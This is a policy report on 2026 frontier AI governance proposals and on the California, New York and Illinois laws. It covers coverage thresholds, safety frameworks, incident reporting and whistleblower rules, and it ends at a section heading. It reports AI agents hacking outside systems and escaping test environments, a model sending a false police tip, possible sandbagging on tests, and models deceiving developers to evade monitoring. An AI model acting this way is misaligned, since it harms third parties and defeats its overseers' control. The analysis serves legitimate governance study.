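# Frontier AI governance frameworks: what the proposals of the United States and others would require, and how they are designed

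## What a frontier AI framework is and why several appeared in 2026

A frontier AI governance framework is a set of rules or commitments for the few companies that build the most capable AI models. It specifies which companies have duties, which dangers they must test for, what they must publish and, in some versions, who can keep a model off the market. Some frameworks, such as California's SB 53, are laws in force, and others are promises companies have made to a government. Most of those that drew attention in the United States in 2026 are proposals for laws that Congress has not passed, and several come from the companies the laws would bind.

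Frontier AI frameworks concern roughly five companies, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same title. More frameworks than that have been proposed, including those that the White House, members of Congress and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put forward between June and November 2026.

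### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that set off much of the debate in 2026, is an example. A chess program that beats every human player is not a frontier model, because it can only play chess. Which models qualify changes as AI improves, so people who draft laws need something they can measure. They have settled on two possible measures, the size of the training run and the model's results on tests.

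Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures a chip's speed.) Anthropic's legislative proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and adds a test of company size. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would take less than twelve days. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed using test results instead in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July. A new standards body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class".

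Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, describes weights as parameters that scale the signals between a network's neurons and so determine how an input becomes an output. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't monitor it, and can try to remove its safeguards. For this reason, weight theft comes first on Anthropic's list of critical safety incidents, which developers would have to report to the government.

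Catastrophic risk has a numerical definition in American drafting. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, sets it at a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that gives one patient bad advice falls well short of that. So do most of the harms that occupy other AI laws: Khan noted that OpenAI's proposal, which has a similarly narrow scope, leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Anthropic's proposal has four categories, and most of the others cover much the same ground:

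- Biological weapons. A model guides someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen.
- Cyberattack. A model finds an unknown flaw in the software that runs a bank or a power grid and writes the program to exploit it.
- Loss of control. An AI system acts against its developer's intentions and gets around the attempts to stop it. There are small-scale cases already: by late September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).
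- Automated research and development. AI systems do research that speeds up any of the other three, for instance by making the next model better at hacking before anyone has built defences against the current one.

A closely related category is recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems doing much of the work of building their more capable successors. A model might design and run the experiments that lead to a better model, which then does the same job faster. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) defines it more loosely, as AI development "itself accelerated by AI", and by that definition the company already sees early signs of it. A coding assistant that saves an engineer an hour a day would meet OpenAI's definition but fall far short of the stricter one. Khan complains that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement under either definition, which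 is a problem for a law that obliges companies to track it.

Nearly every proposal mentions two kinds of company document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample that the research group METR wrote for an imaginary developer, identifies risks, analyses them, and then covers which ones the company will accept. A typical rule might be that if tests show a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the company will not release it until certain filters work. A system card is published with a particular model and reports its tests, capabilities and safeguards. The card for that model would give the result of the pathogen test and describe the filters.

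The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) appears in the American proposals more often than any other government body. It evaluates frontier models and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 5 May 2026, the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, according to a client alert from the accounting firm EY. CSIS names them as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which joined Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are voluntary.

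### Company policies, voluntary commitments and laws

People use the word "framework" for documents with very different legal standing, which causes much confusion. For example, the legal force of a commitment to test every new model for its usefulness to someone making a biological weapon depends on the kind of document that contains it.

If the commitment appears only in a company's own safety framework, the company can rewrite it. Staff, customers and journalists may object, but usually no official is responsible for enforcing it.

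A company may instead make the same commitment to a government, alongside its competitors. They all then agree to the same wording, and a company that backs out does so in front of its rivals and the government, though it breaks no law. President Trump called the agreement that six companies signed with him in September "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

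Once a legislature writes the duty into a statute, the company must comply whether or not it agreed, and the state can seek a penalty for violations.

The categories overlap particularly in the state laws of California and New York, which require large developers to publish a safety framework but leave much of its content to them. What a company writes in its own framework can therefore have legal consequences. Anthropic's proposal would go further by requiring developers to certify to a government agency each year that they had followed their own safety frameworks, with civil penalties for material misrepresentations.

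Executive orders also cause confusion because they bind government agencies, while their effect on companies depends on the text. The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several departments to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models early. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

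Titles can also be confusing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* advises governments on what to require of every large developer, including Anthropic, and has no force unless a legislature adopts it. It is separate from Anthropic's own safety framework.

### From the first commitments to the proposals of 2026

Companies began with voluntary commitments. In July 2023, leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made promises to the Biden White House about testing and security. In May 2024, around the time of an international summit in Seoul, companies signed more voluntary commitments, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS counts 20 signatories.

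California's SB 1047, the first serious attempt at a binding state law, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law that mostly requires disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the comparable RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Meanwhile, a federal executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

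In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group only, because of the risk it posed to computer security. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had backed disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might have missed them. Amodei now wanted binding regulation because, with Mythos, the risks were "clearly here".

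The White House also moved toward oversight, though less far. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which models would be released only after they had been "proven safe". According to EY, the administration shelved an earlier draft of the order after officials and industry raised concerns about innovation. The 2 June version was voluntary and let developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Ten days later, the government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and a sister model, Fable, which CSIS interprets as a sign that the administration's deregulatory approach had limits.

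The proposals appeared in quick succession around these events. OpenAI published its own on the day of the order, and Anthropic followed eight days later. In the same month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives. Hassabis's essay, published on 14 July, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as the private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under federal oversight. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organisation. Three days later, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan also modelled on FINRA.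 The text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July.

By then Sam Altman of OpenAI had also argued in the Financial Times for a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compared his plan with those of Amodei and Hassabis and found that the three largely agreed on outside testing but disagreed on whether government should have the final word. Google and Meta had published positions by the start of November, when *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five companies. Meta stands out in that comparison for rejecting review before release altogether.

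In September the pressure came from the incidents with AI agents and from public opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

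The November elections changed the prospects for a statute, since Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026) placed the essay in the context of the elections in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The essay's title shows that the subject had moved beyond the previous year's disclosure laws to legislation on the speed of development.

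### What each framework has to settle

Anyone who designs a framework, whether a legislator or a company, has to answer the same questions:

- Who is covered? The answer may turn on training compute, test results, revenue or some mixture. A company that the duties apply to is a covered developer.
- What must developers publish, and what may they black out or report to the government alone?
- Who tests? It could be the developer, a government body or an independent evaluator. Testing a model is also a different job from an audit, which checks whether the company follows its safety framework and the law.
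- Who may stop a model, and does that power begin at release or already during training?
- What gives the rules force? Fines and lawsuits are the obvious means, but loss of government contracts or of access to the American market would also work on a company.
- How far do the rules reach? Within the United States this is largely a question of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. Beyond it, the question is whether other countries adopt the same rules.

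The main American proposals and agreements of 2026 answer them in different ways:

| Author | Date (2026) | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | Voluntary early government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities |
| OpenAI | 2 June | A federal law built on the state laws, with mandatory CAISI evaluation but no power to block a release |
| Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, Great American AI Act | June | A bipartisan discussion draft of a federal AI law |
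| Anthropic | 10 June | Independent evaluation for four catastrophic risks, with options for blocking or deterring unsafe models |
| Altman | By mid-July | A US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies |
| Hassabis | 14 July | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, voluntary first and mandatory later |
| Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, FRONTIER Act | 22 July | A federal bill under which licensed outside bodies assess very large developers |
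| Six companies and President Trump, White House Accord | 29 September | Voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside audits |
| Google | By early November | An industry-funded, government-supervised body to which developers certify their own models |
| Meta | By early November | Government access to partly trained models in place of review before release |
| Amodei | 30 November | Five principles for legislation, including on the pace of development |

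## Which developers and models are covered

Frontier AI rules can cover developers and models based on the computing power that went into a model, the size of the company that built it, or what the model can do in tests. Most frameworks combine two of these criteria.

California, New York and Illinois use training compute and revenue to define which developers are covered. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, but smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety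 incidents. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have nearly identical definitions.

The European Union's compute threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and there is no revenue test. A model poses "systemic risk", and attracts the heaviest duties, if it is as capable as the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators presume that a model is this capable once its training compute passes the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the presumption is wrong in its case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

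Anthropic's proposal uses the same compute figure as the EU and adds a size test, which a company meets if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Hassabis proposes using only the Frontier-class benchmark scores, which the standards body would keep updating, instead of a compute figure.

### A worked example

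Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the network makes a prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

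A hypothetical developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer earned $300 million last year, all of it from AI, and spent $1.2 billion on AI research.

| Regime | Where the line falls | Does it cover this developer? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | No. The model used little more than a third of the compute |
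| European Union | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Yes, if the company puts the model on the EU market, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending | Yes, because of its research spending |
| Hassabis | Benchmark scores | Nobody knows until the model takes the tests |

Now suppose the company uses another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. The state laws add this to the original run, so the total is 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the company is a frontier developer in all three states. But it would not have to publish a safety framework, because its revenue is only $300 million.

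As the example shows, the research-spending test covers companies that can train a frontier model with billions of dollars from investors but have little to sell. A revenue test alone would exempt them from most duties. The state laws have a different strength, because they count all the revenue of a company and its affiliates. A large retailer's new AI subsidiary would qualify as large with its first frontier model, even if it had never sold anything.

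### Why legislators use compute

California instructed its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change these definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result.

A developer can easily calculate how much compute a training run will use before it knows how capable the model will be. Outsiders have more trouble checking the figure because companies often keep it secret. CSIS relied on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that in May 2026 listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS inferred from these estimates that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, since it leaves out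 Anthropic and Google.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Only a handful exceed 10²⁶ FLOP now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The EU already has this problem. France and Germany reportedly wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold by itself, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about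 to cross the existing threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

### Dangerous models below the line

A threshold that misses a dangerous model is a worse problem than one that covers too many models, which regulators can raise. Governor Newsom gave the risk of missing dangerous models as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

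Efficiency gains are the most obvious way that dangerous models could fall below the compute thresholds. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given level of hacking skill halved every year, a skill that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in four years, below both the state and the EU thresholds. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

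In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. An early RAISE bill in the New York State Senate covered any model distilled from a frontier model. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that reportedly cost only $6 million to train, although the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more. The clause was later dropped because, according to CSIS, a rule naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways.

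The EU kept a rule on distillation in its guidelines, which add the compute of the original model to that of the distilled one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do the same for quantized models, copies that store the weights less precisely to run on cheaper hardware. This works well when one company makes both models, but a rival that distils someone else's model through its public interface may not know how much compute the original took.

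The state laws also leave out the compute that a model uses after training. Running the 400-billion-parameter model takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ operations, for each token it generates. If it generates a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, it may solve problems that it would otherwise fail, but the compute counted under the laws stays the same.

Capability tests avoid these problems because a small model with a high score qualifies however its developer made it. But benchmarks saturate, which means that the best models all score close to the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. Hassabis would update the evaluations perhaps quarterly and replace saturated benchmarks. He would eventually have the standards body write its own tests and withhold them from the labs, so that nobody can train a model to answer those specific questions.

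Secret questions don't help if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to fail questions about pathogens, or a model could recognise a test and hold back. Hassabis expects labs to want the Frontier label because it would carry "significant prestige". That seems right while the scheme is voluntary. In the plan's second stage, however, a model would have to pass an assessment before its developer could sell it in the United States, so a developer in a hurry would have a reason to keep its model's score just below the Frontier threshold. Test scores also come too late for a developer to know before training whether the rules will apply.

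The EU's combination of a compute threshold and a power to designate models looks better than either measure alone. The threshold triggers an early notice, and the designation power covers small but dangerous models if the Commission notices them in time. California considered a weaker measure, under which the attorney general would have reported developers of such models to the legislature, but covering them would have required a new law. CSIS found that legislators dropped this measure. The final text only acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

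### The objection from smaller developers

A lower or more flexible threshold covers more of the dangerous models, but it brings in smaller companies too, which have fewer lawyers and safety staff. Open-source developers also complain that they cannot meet some duties. For example, the shutdown duty in SB 1047 extended to a model's derivatives, but developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

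Business groups also resisted the much lighter SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed two groups as opponents, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. TechNet, the state's Chamber of Commerce and another industry association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported the bill.

Supporters reply that the thresholds exempt small developers, and this is largely true of the American state laws. On a chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million hours, or $56 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Few small companies spend that on one model, and those that do are exempt from most duties until their revenue passes $500 million. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to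 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Hassabis would exempt all non-frontier models, including those from startups and academia.

The reply is weaker in the EU, which has no revenue test. The EU exempts open-source developers from some of its documentation rules, but not if their model poses systemic risk. A startup that released the model in the worked example would face the same duties as Google, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model was not at the frontier.

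### Models used only inside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, by OpenAI's account, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the break-in was a research model used only internally. A rule that applies only after release would not have covered that model. It would also miss most of the risk from recursive self-improvement, since a lab can use a model to help build its successor long before releasing that model.

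The three state laws do cover internal models, but they require less public disclosure about them. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, but it must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. Large frontier developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but smaller ones don't have to. Anthropic would go further and require a company's public risk reports to include any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones it sells. In Hassabis's plan, labs share a model for review up to 30 days before release, so the plan doesn't cover models they never release.

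In the EU, the duties begin when a company places a model on the market. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that writes the code for a company's chatbot might qualify. It is less clear whether a pure research model would, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Andrš warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope.

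### Foreign and open-weight models

As written, most of these rules also apply to foreign companies. According to Crowell & Moring, the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The EU's rules cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and Hassabis would apply the American assessment to Frontier-class models from any country, open or closed.

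Rules that cover foreign developers can be hard to enforce. A company with no staff or assets in the United States can ignore a fine from a state attorney general. Exclusion from the American market would hurt a foreign company that sells access to its model, but it would do much less against an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. As with stolen weights, the developer cannot monitor what people do with the copies, and no government can recall them.

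Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with the original training. The person who does it is not a frontier developer in California, because the definition requires that person to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original compute, which would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the model in the worked example. These exemptions make sense for the thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but no threshold separates those businesses from the few people with bad intentions.

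### Resilience as a complement

Some dangerous models may always be out of governments' reach, so the second half of Anthropic's framework aims to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive, wherever the capability comes from. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. Governments would run surveillance that can detect an unknown pathogen, and would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. Anthropic also wants agencies to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do today, each in under a week. It proposes a reserve of slow-to-manufacture equipment for power grids and water systems, in case an attack destroys what they have.

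The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a portfolio of defences in which making AI systems behave well is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and say it "must become central".

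Building resilience doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which models are dangerous. Respirators also help in natural pandemics, and patched software also helps against ordinary criminals. But resilience is slow to build. Kapoor and colleagues argue that human and organizational change, more than progress in AI, limits how fast society transforms, and the hospitals and water utilities that need protection change slowly. Anthropic expects the most important investments to take years, and proposes them alongside duties on developers. It also admits that the agenda is much less developed for loss of control and automated research, the two risks that a model can pose without leaving the company.

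## Published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection

Disclosure is the lightest duty lawmakers can impose on the developers they cover. The developer still decides what to build and release, but it must tell the public or the government which dangers it looks for and what it finds. Disclosure is the core of the three American state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do the first parts of Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

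All three are much milder than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Besides its shutdown duty, that bill would have required safety testing and an outside audit every year, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). CSIS adds that it would have put duties on companies that supply computing power and on the auditors themselves. SB 53 has no shutdown duty or compulsory audit, and it puts duties only on developers. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Even SB 53 lost provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

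### From safety framework to system card

The law California enacted requires a large developer to write a safety framework covering ten subjects. The framework must state which test results the developer would treat as a sign of catastrophic risk, such as a model being able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and which safeguards it would then apply. It must also explain how the developer reviews these results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Other subjects include how the developer secures its model weights, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

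The law sets no particular standard for what the company writes on each subject, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted. A developer could treat its model as dangerous if the model helps a novice with one step of making a pathogen, or only if it helps with every step. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois ask how the company "approaches" it. New York's regulator can also write rules to implement the act, so it is better placed to object to a vague framework.

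The company then publishes the framework and must follow it. If the company promises in it to hold back a model until certain filters work, releasing the model without them is a violation. That gives the company a reason to promise little, since a commitment to "appropriate safeguards" is very hard to break. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and it has 30 days to publish any material change with a justification. Read literally, this rule would let the company drop the promise about filters, release the model, and publish the change and its justification a few weeks later.

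A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The Illinois General Assembly also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, to make it easier to verify companies' claims about their models.

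Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Redacting the results of a bioweapons test makes sense, because the full results could show an attacker which steps the model is good at. But a company could also redact a result because it is embarrassing, and readers of the public version could not tell the difference.

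Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

### The three state laws compared

The California and Illinois measures and the amended RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website share most of their wording. They differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and treatment of employees.

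| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and annual audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
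| If there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff, who can sue | None in the act | Safety staff, but no new right to sue |
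| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The fines are small for large developers, which have revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is under 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, and far less for Google. A company that commits many violations could pay more, and the publicity of a lawsuit might hurt it more than the fine. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. In all three states the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident.

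Registration may constrain developers more. New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the developer's main owners and gives the regulator someone to contact. But the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

### Which incidents developers must report

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

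- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

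The first three categories apply only after harm has occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws until someone was hurt. The second category is even narrower because the threshold for catastrophic risk is high, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion in property damage.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment, was the law's first prominent test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's text supports that position. The hack looks like a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it caused no known injuries. The fourth category might have been arguable, but breaking out of a test environment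 is not necessarily deception, and the state would also have had to find that the breakout materially increased catastrophic risk. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho's news outlet that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

A smaller incident the same month shows the gap more clearly. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

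None of the four categories covers the tip. Nobody gained access to the model's weights, and a single spam message falls far short of a catastrophic risk. The developer arguably lost control of the model, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury. The model made a false statement to the police, but the fourth category covers only deception of the developer. Haiku is also Anthropic's smallest line of models. If this one took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, it is not a frontier model under these laws, and reporting would be encouraged but voluntary.

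Shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped much either. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which stops it from delaying its report with a long internal inquiry. But a company that doesn't notice what its model has done can take two months to report it without breaking any of these rules. The report would have gone to a state agency in Sacramento, Albany or Springfield, with no duty to tell the police in Philadelphia unless someone was in imminent danger.

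Anthropic's proposed definition would not cover the tip either. It improves on the state laws by making any theft of model weights reportable, even if no one is injured, but it still requires death or bodily injury before a loss of control is reportable. To cover both July incidents, the definition would have to include unauthorized actions by a model on other people's systems. Because agents make minor mistakes all the time, this could produce more reports than a small state office can handle. One solution would be to require quick reports of serious cases, such as break-ins, and a periodic list of the rest.

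California's government now wants to expand incident reporting. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on this and other subjects. The recommendations appeared on 18 November, after dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations have no force until the legislature acts on them.

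### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a published safety framework matches what the company does. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

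California allows employees who suffer retaliation to sue. If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Directors see the reports at least every quarter, except any in which they are accused.

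The weak point of SB 53's whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a data-centre engineer who finds a disabled monitoring system probably doesn't, and a contractor is not an employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" goes too far, because SB 53 leaves the state's general whistleblower law in place, and that law still lets other employees report violations. But SB 53 doesn't protect those employees when they report a danger that breaks no law, and many dangers will be legal because there are so few binding safety standards.

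Illinois copied California's protections, including the definition of a covered employee, and added its emergency management agency as a place to report. But Illinois left out the rules on burden of proof and legal fees, and its law creates no new right to sue. New York's act has no whistleblower section. Anthropic's framework would cover contractors as well as employees and would protect anyone who reports in good faith.

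### What Anthropic's framework would add

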